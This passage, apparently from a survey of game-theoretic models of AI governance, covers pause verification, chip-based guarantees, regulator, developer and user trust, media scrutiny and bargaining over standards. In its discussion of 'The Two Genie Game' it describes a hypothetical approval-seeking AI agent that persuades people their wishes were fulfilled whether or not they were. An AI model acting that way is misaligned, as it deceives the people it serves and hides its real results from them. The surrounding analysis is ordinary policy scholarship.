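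Monitoring must also cost each country no more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race, and that cost rises during the pause. Computing power keeps growing while development stands still, so a follower that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. With less time to respond, the countries need more intensive monitoring, and after 18.9 months its cost exceeds the 1.5 gain. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

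The dates depend on assumed values and on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself. In the same scenario, the leader would still reach the final level of capability first if it restarted on schedule. But faster computing in Gan's model leaves less time to catch a cheat. This adds to the problem in the RAND model, where a nearer AGI leaves fewer rounds in which to punish one.

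Mutual advancement remains an equilibrium however good the monitoring is, because a country that pauses while its rival advances gets 0.6, less than the 1 it would get by also advancing. Without monitoring, Gan's game is a prisoner's dilemma, and this race is its only stable outcome. Monitoring adds a second, which creates a selection problem.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, look at verification by the chips themselves. Each AI chip would carry a secure processor that could prove to outsiders how its owner had used it, or block forbidden uses. In their model two powers have an agreement, and either can covertly break it. Once the other finds out, an unrestricted race begins. The agreement is stable if:

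U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, on a scale where keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race and catastrophe are each worth 0. P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the probability that the first power to defect wins.

Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 as a reasonable value for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom). The agreement is then stable as long as a defector's chance of winning is below 0.74, so a power would need odds of about three to one in its favor to gain by cheating. They think fast detection would make such odds very unlikely, because the other side could respond before the defector built much of a lead.

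The threshold is sensitive to how much a state wants to win. If U(W) is 2, it falls to 0.56, although a P(doom) of one third would bring it back to 0.75. Aarne and Petrie write that cooperation is stable whatever the defector's chance of winning if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W). The two formulas agree when U(W) is 2, but when it is 4, P(doom) would have to exceed 75%, not 25%. They concede that most states would rather lose to a rival than perish, which makes racing more attractive than the model implies.

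P(W | D) depends on how the chips work. If they only report violations, the other side can respond at once, so P(W | D) stays fairly close to 0.5. But both sides still have large amounts of unrestricted computing power, so a very fast race could follow if the agreement collapsed. Chips that block violations prevent most cheating, but a state that found a way around the block would have a bigger advantage because its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

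A state that is already ahead may not want to sign. With an 80% chance of winning and the same U(W) of 1.5, it would prefer the agreement only if P(doom) were above about 17%. The weaker state could offer concessions to make up the difference, which would produce an unequal agreement.

Fear can also undo an agreement that satisfies the inequality. With the original values and a 60% chance of winning for whoever defects first, defecting first is worth 0.81 and defecting second 0.54. Both are worse than the 1 from keeping the agreement, but a state convinced its rival is about to cheat would want to defect first.

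### Choosing whether to be transparent

A state can prove its compliance only if it knows what its own companies are doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Sytsma and Moon, 2026) therefore treats transparency as a choice that comes before restraint. In the first stage of its model, each state decides how much oversight to impose on its AI industry beyond what its domestic policy requires. In the second, the states deal with each other repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each period they can comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

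Sytsma and Moon find that mutual doubt can keep both states from making their actions verifiable, even when both would prefer restraint. A state that doubts the other will do so has little reason to accept the burden of opening up its industry.

The example game at c = 1 can illustrate this, though the numbers are not from their model. Suppose that if both states build oversight, restraint works and each gets 7. Otherwise, they race and each gets 6. Building oversight lowers a state's payoff by 0.4, because it takes money and exposes secrets.

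| | The other builds oversight | The other stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Build oversight** | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| **Stay opaque** | 6 | 6 |

This is a stag hunt. Both states prefer that both build oversight, but each should build it only if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to do so. If oversight costs one state 0.8, that state needs to be 80% confident. If it costs more than 1, that state stays opaque whatever the other does, and restraint is impossible. Sytsma and Moon similarly conclude that whether restraint is feasible depends on whichever rival finds transparency more costly. They suggest that a state consider helping its rival build oversight, through technical assistance or shared monitoring platforms.

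Oversight would consist of licences, facility audits, incident reports and registers of computing power. Sytsma and Moon want governments to treat these measures as part of their security policy, because they supply the evidence that any agreement would need. They also recommend verification methods that keep sensitive information hidden, which would reduce the drawbacks of transparency.

Oversight deters some kinds of cheating more than others. A state that expects to be harmed by any catastrophe it causes already has some reason not to cheat, but one that cheats to reach AGI first will stop only if it fears detection. As in the repeated race, detection deters less when AGI seems close, because little time remains for punishment. Sytsma and Moon conclude that at that stage, only measures that link a state's position after AGI to its earlier conduct may still deter cheating. They advise states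 to develop these measures early, while the threat of ordinary punishment can still support them.

### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

The agreements so far require both sides to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a bargain in which only the weaker side gives up pursuing the most dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

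The two states in their model accumulate knowledge through research, and discoveries come at random. Knowledge brings immediate benefits, and at some unknown level it yields "transformative AI", a breakthrough that brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Research also causes occasional failures that harm both states. Unlike in the RAND model, a lead persists from one period to the next.

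Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to how they would have acted without a deal. While the deal holds, the leader can be sure of reaching transformative AI first, the laggard gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without having to do the research, and both suffer fewer failures because only the leader experiments.

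Stafford and Trager find that a large gap prevents a race when the immediate benefits of research are low enough, since a laggard with no hope of winning then has little reason to continue. When those benefits are higher, even a distant laggard keeps researching, and the leader will share only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat. In one of their examples, the bargain works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more, the leader prefers not to share.

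Higher stakes can make this bargain easier to reach. When the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1 in the same example, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to offer a deal. If both the benefits of winning and the harm from losing are large, the leader is willing to share with a rival that is further behind.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race has a weakness that sharing avoids. The leader pulls further ahead while it pays, and the laggard may eventually fall too far behind for its threat to race to matter. The leader would then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will resume research before that point, and a leader that foresees the laggard's move may never agree to pay. Sharing keeps the gap constant and so preserves the threat. Stafford and Trager also find cases where payments work and sharing does not, for instance because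 a bigger gap makes a race less likely.

Some of these bargains survive even if one side cannot monitor the other at all. A laggard that could research in secret may still prefer not to if transformative AI is far off or failures would do serious harm. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them on a fixed schedule instead. That arrangement may break down through bad luck. A leader that has found nothing new for a long time may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

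The historical model for the bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts only restricted the spread of nuclear weapons. States without these weapons, several of which could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between states that had them and states that didn't. The final text committed the parties to sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that one historian of the treaty rejects this reading and argues that the United States had not committed to helping the states that gave up weapons.

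The treaty also shows the danger of sharing. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. In an AI bargain, too, the knowledge that keeps the laggard's threat credible would help the laggard catch up if it returned to the race.

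## Why can regulators, developers and users settle into trust or into neglect?

A national regulator can fine AI developers that violate safety rules, but like the landowner in the stag hunt, it may prefer not to act, because enforcement costs money. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) models the regulator's decision together with those of developers and users.

### A game between three groups

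Each encounter brings together one user, one developer and one regulator. The user either trusts an AI system and adopts it, or refuses. The developer either complies with the safety rules or violates them, and the regulator either enforces the rules or neglects them. The payoffs depend on the quantities below, with values that appear in the paper's simulations:

- A user gains b_U = 4 from adopting a safe system and εb_U from adopting an unsafe one. With ε = −0.5, an unsafe system costs the user 2. A positive ε would mean that even an unsafe system is worth having.
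- A developer earns b_P = 4 when the user adopts its system. Complying costs c_P = 0.5. A developer that violates the rules loses u = 1.5 if the user adopts and the regulator enforces.
- A regulator receives b_R = 4 when the user adopts. Enforcing costs c_R = 0.5, and punishing a violation costs a further v = 0.5.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), which had language models play the three roles, interprets b_R as funding from taxes on AI sales, or as extra public investment in regulation when more people use AI. The table gives the payoffs when the user trusts.

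| Developer and regulator | User | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies, enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies, neglects | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Violates, enforces | −2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Violates, neglects | −2 | 4 | 4 |

When the user refuses, a complying developer and an enforcing regulator each lose the 0.5 they spent, and everyone else gets 0.

Alalawi and colleagues do not assume that anyone works out a best reply. They suppose that people sometimes compare themselves with others in their own group and copy those who are doing better. For large groups, a set of equations called replicator dynamics describes this process. If t is the share of users who trust, then

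rate of change of t = t(1 − t) × (payoff from trusting − payoff from refusing)

Suppose half the developers comply, so that trusting is worth 1 on average and refusing is worth 0. The share of users who trust then grows at a rate of 0.09 when it is 10% and 0.25 when it is 50%. Imitation is fastest when a group is evenly split and stops when all its members behave alike, because there is nobody different to copy.

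Every corner state, in which each group is unanimous, is therefore at rest, but it may not be stable. It is stable if any few users, developers or regulators who start to act differently earn less than the rest of their group, so that their behaviour disappears. If they earn more, others copy them and the group moves away from the corner.

Let s be the share of developers who comply and r the share of regulators who enforce. The table below shows how much each group gains by cooperating in three versions of the game. In the second and third versions, a regulator that catches a violation receives a reward w.

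| Gain from cooperating | Baseline | Rewards for regulators | Conditional trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who trust | b_U[s + ε(1 − s)] | Same as baseline | r × b_U[s + ε(1 − s)] |
| Developers who comply | utr − c_P | Same as baseline | Same as baseline |
| Regulators who enforce | −c_R − vt(1 − s) | −c_R + (w − v)t(1 − s) | −c_R + b_Rt + (w − v)t(1 − s) |

### Why nobody enforces in the baseline game

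In the baseline version, a regulator always loses by enforcing. It loses 0.5 if all developers comply and up to 1 if some don't, because punishing them costs extra. Neither the funding b_R nor the size of the fine changes this. The regulator receives the funding whenever users adopt, whether or not it checks anything, and the fine falls on developers and doesn't enter the regulator's payoff.

Once regulators stop enforcing, developers save 0.5 by violating the rules. Users then reject the unsafe systems if ε is negative and adopt them if ε is positive. At ε = 0.2, for example, each user gets 0.8 from an unsafe system, compared with 4 from a safe one. Users trust AI in this outcome and it is stable, but it is not what a government wants from regulation. The game has only one stable corner whether ε is negative or positive, so the problem of selecting between equilibria does not arise.

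### Rewards for catching violations

In one set of simulations, the government pays regulators for each violation they catch, and the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5. If all users trust, regulators gain from enforcing as long as more than a third of developers violate the rules. Full cooperation still can't last, because when every developer complies there are no violations to catch, and a regulator that keeps enforcing loses 0.5.

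When enough users trust, developers and regulators go through a cycle. If developers violate the rules, regulators gain by enforcing them, and enforcement then makes compliance the better choice for developers. Once developers comply, regulators have nothing to catch, so they stop enforcing and violations return. Averaged over a full cycle with all users trusting, two thirds of developers comply and one third of regulators enforce. Users get an average payoff of 2, half of what they would get if every developer complied.

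A larger fine doesn't raise average compliance in this cycle. Doubling the fine, u, to 3 halves the average share of regulators who enforce, from a third to a sixth, because less enforcement is then enough to make developers comply. Average compliance depends on the regulators' incentives, and would rise from 67% to 90% if the reward exceeded the cost of punishing by 5 instead of 1.5.

Alalawi and colleagues call the pattern a stable limit cycle, meaning one that draws in nearby paths. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) shows that when two groups' payoffs depend only on what the other group does, a mixture of strategies in both groups never attracts nearby states. This suggests a weaker kind of stability, because developers and regulators are in that position once all users trust. Their behaviour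 then circles around the average without settling there.

The game can also end in neglect, with no trust, no compliance and no enforcement. In the simulations in *Trust AI Regulation?* with ε = −0.5, this happens if only a tenth of each group cooperates at the start, but the groups reach the cycle if half does. At ε = −1, both starting points lead to neglect. The paper also lists full trust and compliance without enforcement as stable when ε is negative, but that appears to be a mistake, since a developer that broke the rules would save c_P and face no penalty.

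### Trust that depends on enforcement

The other remedy relies on users. Alalawi and colleagues assume that everyone can see a regulator's reputation, and that users who are willing to trust will adopt an AI system only if its regulator enforces the rules. A regulator that neglects its work then loses the funding that comes with adoption. Unlike a reward for catching violations, this incentive remains when every developer complies.

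The payoff differences for conditional trust show whether each corner is stable.

| Gain from cooperating | When everyone cooperates | When nobody cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Users | b_U = 4 | 0 |
| Developers | u − c_P = 1 | −c_P = −0.5 |
| Regulators | b_R − c_R = 3.5 | −c_R = −0.5 |

Full cooperation is stable if the fine exceeds the cost of complying and the funding from adoption exceeds the cost of enforcing.

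When nobody cooperates, a developer that complies or a regulator that enforces loses 0.5. A user who trusts only enforced systems finds none to adopt, and so gets the same payoff as a user who refuses everything. The share of users willing to trust can therefore take many values without changing anyone's payoff, so the equilibria form a continuous line. Alalawi and colleagues leave out the stability analysis for this version, but Song and colleagues describe a simpler game with the same feature. After a disturbance, the groups return to the line, but not necessarily to the same point. In the game with conditional trust, a small disturbance to neglect likewise ends at a nearby point, with slightly more or fewer willing users and still no enforcement or compliance.

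This holds as long as few users are willing to trust. If no developer complies, a regulator gains by enforcing once the share of users willing to trust, t, exceeds c_R/(b_R + w − v). If the reward only covers the cost of punishing (w = v), this threshold is 0.5/4, or one eighth of users.

Both regimes can therefore persist with the same payoffs, and the starting shares decide between them. With w = v and ε = −0.5, some starting conditions lead to a clear result:

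- If fewer than an eighth of users are willing to trust and fewer than a third of developers comply, all three shares fall. Trusting is a bad bet for users, regulators can't recover their costs, and developers have little to fear. A start with a tenth of each group cooperating leads to neglect.
- If more than a third of developers comply and the product of t and r exceeds a third, all three shares rise until everyone cooperates. A start with half of each group cooperating soon gets there. Compliance dips slightly at first, because t × r is only a quarter, and then recovers as more regulators enforce.

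Between these regions, the result depends on which group changes its behaviour fastest. Suppose a fifth of users are willing to trust and almost no developer complies. Regulators then gain by enforcing, so more of them do, but users who take enforcement as a sign of safety adopt unsafe systems and lose 2 each. Even if every regulator enforces, a developer gains by complying only if more than a third of users trust. Users may therefore stop trusting before developers have a reason to comply.

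Alalawi and colleagues also simulated groups of 100 members who occasionally change strategy at random. These rare changes can favour one stable outcome over another in the long run. When enforcement cost 0.5, conditional trust led to widespread cooperation whatever the reward for catching violations, and whether ε was positive or negative. When enforcement cost 5, more than the 4 that regulators earn from adoption, full cooperation could not last.

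In that case, cautious users may be worse off than users who trust unconditionally. At ε = 0.2, users who trusted unconditionally would get 0.8 from unsafe systems, while users who waited for enforcement that never came would get nothing. This is why the simulations showed lower adoption under conditional trust. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their own capacity to test AI systems, which would lower the cost of enforcement. They also recommend that governments require developers to register their models, so that users can tell which evaluation applies to which system.

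Games of this kind often have more than one stable outcome. Song and colleagues drew a million random sets of payoffs for games with two groups and another million for games with three. They found at least two stable equilibria in 34.62% of the two-group games and 41.42% of the three-group games. These percentages are only a rough guide, because real payoffs are not random draws and because these games add up payoffs from meetings between pairs, whereas a fine in the model of AI regulation depends on all three groups at once.

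### Media as a source of information

Few users could judge a regulator's reputation for themselves. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds the media and other commentators as a fourth group with interests of its own. A commentator can spend resources on an investigation, which guarantees a correct recommendation, or issue an uninformed recommendation that may be wrong. Correct recommendations improve the commentator's reputation and wrong ones damage it. Users either follow the recommendations or never adopt AI.

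The outcome depends on whom the commentators investigate. If they all investigate developers, users adopt only safe systems. With the earlier payoffs, a developer then gets 3.5 by complying and nothing by violating the rules, so it complies without any threat of a fine. Regulators have no reason to enforce, because users adopt the safe systems anyway. In one stable outcome, therefore, everyone except the regulators cooperates. Balabanova and colleagues describe such media scrutiny as a "soft" form of regulation that could stand in for formal rules where none exist.

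If commentators investigate regulators instead, users adopt only where a regulator enforces. Cooperation by all four groups is then stable under the same conditions as before, u > c_P and b_R > c_R, provided commentators gain more than they lose by investigating.

A commentator benefits from investigating when the cost is less than the chance that an uninformed recommendation is wrong, multiplied by the difference in reputation between being right and being wrong. For example, if uninformed recommendations are wrong half the time, and a commentator gains 1 for being right and loses 1 for being wrong, investigating must cost less than 1. Balabanova and colleagues therefore stress that good governance depends on the costs and incentives of high-quality commentary.

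Their model assumes that uninformed recommendations are just as likely to be wrong when every developer complies as when none does. This may overstate the incentive to investigate. In a market where all systems are safe, a commentator could recommend everything without checking and never be wrong. Commentators might then stop investigating for the same reason that regulators stop enforcing when they depend on catching violations.

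Neglect remains stable in both versions if unsafe AI harms users. Investigating costs money and gains nothing when nobody follows the recommendations. A user who did follow them would sometimes adopt an unsafe system because of an uninformed recommendation. With a 50% error rate and a loss of 2 from unsafe AI, that user loses 1 on average. Neglect is therefore more secure than in the model without media, where users lose nothing by being willing to trust.

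In the simulations in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), the same payoffs also lead to either lasting but fluctuating cooperation or universal defection, depending on the starting conditions. The fluctuations begin when users who rely on good media make it unprofitable to sell unsafe systems. Other users can then trust every system without checking, and their numbers grow. Unsafe developers return to exploit these users, until the remaining users of good media stop the developers from spreading further.

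### Conditions for full cooperation against AI misinformation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, apply the same method to false information. AI companies choose whether to generate real or false information, users choose whether to adopt it, and a government regulator chooses whether to regulate. The state in which companies generate real information, users adopt it and the government regulates is stable under three conditions:

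- For companies, the reward for compliance, the fine for false information, the market return on real information and the damage to reputation from false information must together exceed the cost of producing real information.
- For users, the value of accurate information and the loss from going without it must together exceed the cost of adopting it.
- For the government, the direct benefit of regulating, the loss it would suffer by not regulating and its return when users adopt real information must together exceed the cost of regulation.

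For the system to settle in the opposite corner, with only false information, no adoption and no regulation, the harm from false information plus the cost of adopting must exceed the loss from not adopting. The government's cost of regulation must also exceed its direct benefit plus the loss it avoids.

The government gets a return from adoption only when users adopt, so this return appears only in the conditions for full cooperation. As a result, full cooperation and neglect can both be stable. Suppose that the direct benefit and the avoided loss add up to 11, the return from adoption is 4, and the conditions for companies and users hold. If regulation costs less than 11, the government regulates whether or not anyone adopts, so neglect isn't stable. If it costs more than 15, full cooperation isn't stable. If it costs between 11 and 15, both outcomes are stable.

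If regulating costs 12, the government gains from it only when the share of honest companies multiplied by the share of adopting users exceeds a quarter. Simulations by Li and colleagues illustrate how this can keep a government from regulating. In a set of runs where companies came to produce false information and users stopped adopting, raising the return from adoption did not affect whether the government regulated, but raising the direct benefit of regulating or the loss from not regulating did.

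Under Li and colleagues' stability conditions, companies have enough reason to produce real information for users who adopt it, even without regulation, if the market return and the damage to reputation together exceed the cost of producing it. Fines, rewards, sales and reputation can therefore substitute for one another, as long as their sum is large enough. These conditions are less strict than the paper's conclusion that neither regulation nor market incentives can curb misinformation alone.

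Other corners of the model are stable but clearly bad. For example, the government may regulate while companies produce false information because honesty costs too much, and users adopt it because they would lose more by going without.

### An outcome that people cannot leave

A stable regime can be bad despite good intentions and strict audits. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) studies a village where two genies represent two kinds of AI agent. One genie seeks approval and persuades people that it has fulfilled their wishes, whether or not it has. The other audits each wish for harm to the wisher and the community, and may modify or refuse it. The auditing genie is less useful to the individual, and people who haven't used it tend to undervalue it.

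Villagers tell each other what happened to their wishes. As more of them use the audited genie, more learn of the unaudited genie's deceptions, so the audited genie looks more attractive. Villagers occasionally compare results with someone who uses a different genie and tend to switch if that person seems better off.

If the audited genie looks worse when almost nobody uses it and better when almost everyone does, there is a critical level of adoption in between. Suppose, for illustration, that its perceived advantage is −2 plus 5 times the share of villagers who use it. The advantage is then zero at 40% adoption, which is the critical level. Below that level the village tends to drift back to the approval-seeking genie, and above it the whole village will very probably adopt the audited one.

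The village may not reach that level in time, because its shared resources, which could stand for computing power or patience, only decrease. In a large community, many people would have to switch to the audited genie while it still looked worse to them, and this could take longer than the resources last. Lewis-Sandy therefore derives an upper limit on the community's effective size, which is its number of independent sources of experience. A large group whose members all repeat the same stories counts as a small one.

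Once everyone uses the audited genie, they can no longer leave it. Whether that is good depends on the audit, which scores four kinds of harm (greed, ego, aggression and deceit) and gives them weights that may differ from the villagers' own. Suppose the audited genie's choices reduce deceit by 3 but increase aggression by 1. If the audit gives deceit a weight of 1 and aggression a weight of 0.1, it records a gain of 2.9, while villagers with the opposite weights suffer a loss of 0.7. Even an audit that matches the villagers' values can lock in a policy whose harms appear only after everyone has adopted it.

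Once everyone in the model uses the same genie, no one can leave it, partly because people switch only by copying others and there is no alternative left to copy. In a real market, a new company or a few curious users could try something else, though it might not appeal to them until many others joined. A community that wants to correct an audit would do better to compare the audit's weights with people's values, through surveys or public deliberation, before adoption passes the critical level.

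## What decides the outcome when countries want different common rules?

In most of the games discussed so far, one stable outcome is better for everyone. Countries negotiating common rules for AI often have no such obvious target, because each wants its own rules to become the shared standard.

### The standards game

Suppose two sides each choose between the first side's rules for testing AI models and the second side's. If they choose the same rules, companies can test a model once and sell it in both markets. The side whose rules are chosen gains more, because its companies and inspectors already use them. The first number in each cell is the first side's payoff.

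| | Second side uses the first side's rules | Second side uses its own rules |
|---|---|---|
| **First side uses its own rules** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **First side uses the second side's rules** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Both common standards are equilibria, because a side that abandoned either one would reduce its own payoff to 1. A standard is payoff dominant if it is at least as good as the other for both sides and better for one. Neither standard is payoff dominant, because switching from one to the other always lowers one side's payoff by 1.

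Caution doesn't help either. A side that thinks the other is equally likely to choose either set of rules expects a payoff of 2 from choosing its own and 1.5 from choosing the other's. If both sides reason this way, both insist on their own rules and get 1 each. In a third equilibrium, each side insists on its own rules with probability two thirds. The sides end up with different rules five times in nine, and each expects about 1.67, less than the 2 it would get if both used the other side's rules.

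Game theorists used to call this game the battle of the sexes. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes*, calls it a "mixed-motive coordination game". Farrell notes that the political scientist Jack Knight used such games to argue that power shapes social rules more than most economists think.

Suppose that separate rules are now worth 2.5 to the second side, perhaps because its home market is large enough to support its companies. It would then refuse the first side's standard, which gives it only 2. The second side's standard becomes the only equilibrium, since the first side still prefers 2 to 1 and the second prefers 3 to 2.5. The second side gets the standard it wants without threatening anyone, because it has less to lose if they fail to agree. If separate rules were worth more than 3 to the second side, it would prefer them to either common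 standard.

### Power and the Pareto frontier

An outcome lies on the Pareto frontier if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the original game, both common standards are on the frontier and separate rules are not. Krasner (1991) argued in *Global Communications and National Power* that research on international cooperation had concentrated on how states reach the frontier, when the real disputes are over which point on it they will reach. Better information and well-designed institutions can help states reach the frontier, but Krasner thought that relative power determines where on it they end up.

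His evidence came from communications. Before the 1970s, governments divided up the radio spectrum with little conflict, because they mainly wanted to avoid interfering with each other's signals. New technologies then changed what states wanted and how much power they had. States began to contest the division of the spectrum, and bargaining power largely decided the results. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, no regime developed and the stronger states did as they pleased.

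*Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) describes three uses of power in Krasner's account. A powerful state can decide who takes part in the talks, arrange to move first, or change the other side's payoffs through threats and promises. In the original standards game, if the second side faced a trade penalty of more than 2 whenever it used its own rules, it would do best to adopt the first side's rules, whatever the first side chose.

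Institutions can give weaker states some influence too. Each member of the International Telecommunication Union had one vote, so the technologically advanced countries could not completely ignore poorer ones when allocating spectrum and satellite orbits. But Hasenclever and colleagues also cite a study by Kai-Uwe Schrogl, who found that the satellite regime's egalitarian principles helped poorer countries press for reform only because their material position had improved as well.

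### Why a longer future can delay agreement

The standards game needs no inspectors, because a side that secretly abandoned the common standard would only hurt itself. Most agreements don't enforce themselves in this way. Testing AI models costs money, for example, so a government that has signed up to a common standard may be tempted to let its own companies skip some of the tests. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states usually face both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma, rather than one or the other. They first have to agree on terms, and then have to keep each other to them.

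In the first phase of Fearon's model, two states want different deals and each waits for the other to give in. The lack of an agreement harms both while they wait. Once one concedes, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal, and any cheating goes unnoticed for a while. As in the repeated race, a deal is easier to enforce if the states care more about the future and detect cheating sooner. Between equally powerful states, a balanced deal is also easier to enforce than a lopsided one, because a lopsided deal gives the state with the worse terms more reason to cheat.

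But caring about the future also makes holding out for better terms more worthwhile. Suppose the payoffs of the original standards game arrive every year and both sides discount the future at 10% a year. A side loses 1 for each year it holds out, because it gets 1 instead of the 2 it could have by conceding. If the other side concedes first, the side that held out gains an extra 1 every year from then on, which is worth 10 today. Waiting is just worthwhile if the other side concedes at a rate of 10% a year. When both concede at this rate, agreement takes five years on average. If the discount rate falls to 5%, the gain is worth 20, each side concedes at half the previous rate, and the average delay doubles to ten years.

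Fearon's general formula for the average delay can be written as

delay = g / [r(k₁ + k₂)]

where g is the yearly advantage of the better deal over the worse one, r is the discount rate, and k₁ and k₂ are what each state loses per year by having no agreement instead of its worse deal. A bigger prize lengthens the standoff and a more painful stalemate shortens it. In Fearon's own example, with g = 1, both values of k equal to 5 and a discount rate of 10%, the average delay is one year. The formula applies to equilibria in which neither side gives in at once. The game has other equilibria in which agreement comes sooner.

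States rarely know how much a stalemate hurts the other side. In a second version of the model, each state loses between 1 and 2 a year while the stalemate lasts, and only that state knows the exact amount. At a discount rate of 10%, a state losing 2 a year concedes immediately, one losing 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one losing 1.2 for about eleven. The state that needs the agreement less gets its way, as Krasner would expect, but it may take years of deadlock to find out which state that is.

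Fearon's argument also weakens the inference from Krasner's cases that cheating hardly matters. If states expect that nobody could enforce an agreement, they have little reason to negotiate seriously and may settle for a vague declaration. Serious negotiations therefore tend to take place where enforcement is manageable, and someone who studies only those negotiations will miss areas where states never got as far as arguing over terms and where cheating may matter a great deal.

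If governments expect AGI within a year or two, they have less to gain from holding out for better terms, but also less time to punish a country that breaks the agreement. If they expect today's AI rules to shape the industry for decades, they can enforce an agreement more easily but have more reason to fight over its terms. Tingley adds that when a side expects to lose bargaining strength, valuing the future more gives it more reason to choose conflict now. A country that is falling behind in AI could be in that position.

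The model's result depends heavily on allowing only two possible deals. Governments could also combine one side's testing methods with the other's reporting rules, or one could pay the other to accept its standard. Fearon acknowledges that when states can make any offer and know each other's payoffs, models typically predict immediate agreement. With private information, long delays still occur in some equilibria but not in others. Theories of fair bargaining are meant to identify which compromise the parties should choose, but they don't ensure that anyone offers it in time.

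### Moving first

A side can avoid the standoff by committing itself before the other chooses. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) models regulators and AI companies this way, as players in a Stackelberg game. The leader chooses first, knowing that the follower will see the choice and respond in its own interest. The leader therefore works out the follower's best response to each possible move and picks the move that gives the leader the best result.

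The regulator in this model wants to reduce the risks of AI, and the company wants the highest return after regulatory costs. Whichever moves first, the regulator by setting standards or the company by developing products, takes the other's reaction into account. The equilibrium usually depends on who moves first. Zhang and colleagues recommend that companies lead in ordinary civilian uses, such as shopping recommendations, where mistakes do little harm and regulators can't easily foresee how the technology will develop. They recommend that regulators lead in military and safety-critical uses, and wherever AI systems exceed a certain level of capability.

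In the original standards game, the side that commits first gets 3. If the first side commits to its own rules, the second gets 2 by adopting them and 1 by keeping its own, so it adopts them. If the second side leads, the result is reversed. But moving first helps much less when the follower has a good alternative. If the second side gets 2.5 from separate rules, it would keep its own even after the first side committed, leaving the first side with 1. The first side does better to adopt the second's rules and get 2.

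The first side would do even better by offering an incentive, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a special case of their model. If it pays the second side 0.6 to accept its standard, the second side gets 2.6 and the first keeps 2.4.

Hasenclever and colleagues note that the first player can dictate the result only if the other thinks its choice is irrevocable. Suppose the first side announces its rules but can later switch to the second side's, which lowers its payoff by k. If the second side refuses to follow, the first gets 1 by standing firm and 2 − k by giving in, so its commitment is believable only if k is greater than 1. A statute that companies have already spent money to comply with, and that a parliament would have to vote to change, is much harder to reverse than a press release. The other side must also learn of the commitment before making its own, because if both sides bind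 themselves to their own rules, each gets 1.

Zhang and colleagues discuss assigning the role of leader. A legislature can do this to some extent at home by requiring approval before a product goes on sale, but nobody can assign the role among countries. So a government that wants to lead has to act early and make its rules hard to reverse.

### Four end states for AI rules

Companies also affect the outcome because they can move work to a country with easier rules, withdraw from a market, or apply one country's rules everywhere. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes the interaction between governments and companies as a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate conduct within its borders. Companies then comply, leave, or evade the rules by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving customers in that country. Finally, the government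 either tolerates the evasion or extends its rules to conduct abroad.

Google Books is an example of the second step. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on copyright's fair-use defence, but people in Europe could use the service too. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 is an example of the third step. After a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress used the Act to require American companies to produce data under a warrant wherever they stored it.

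When several countries regulate, companies can also share their gains from evasion with governments that offer light regulation. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, which gained well-paid jobs and exports while other EU countries bore part of the cost. Other governments may respond by extending their own rules abroad, negotiating, or blocking foreign products. The result depends mainly on how much governments' preferences differ and how much companies save by selling the same product everywhere.

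| End state | What produces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate local regimes | Adapting products is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Different rules are expensive, and governments can bridge their differences | Cooperation on merger review |
| One jurisdiction's rules spread abroad | Companies prefer a single product, and other governments don't insist on different rules | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C after an EU mandate |
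| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google's and Meta's departure from China |

In the standards game, the first and last rows would both count as separate rules, but they differ in how much a common standard would have been worth. The third row, often called the Brussels effect, resembles a successful first move, except that companies follow the first mover's rules and other governments only have to let them.

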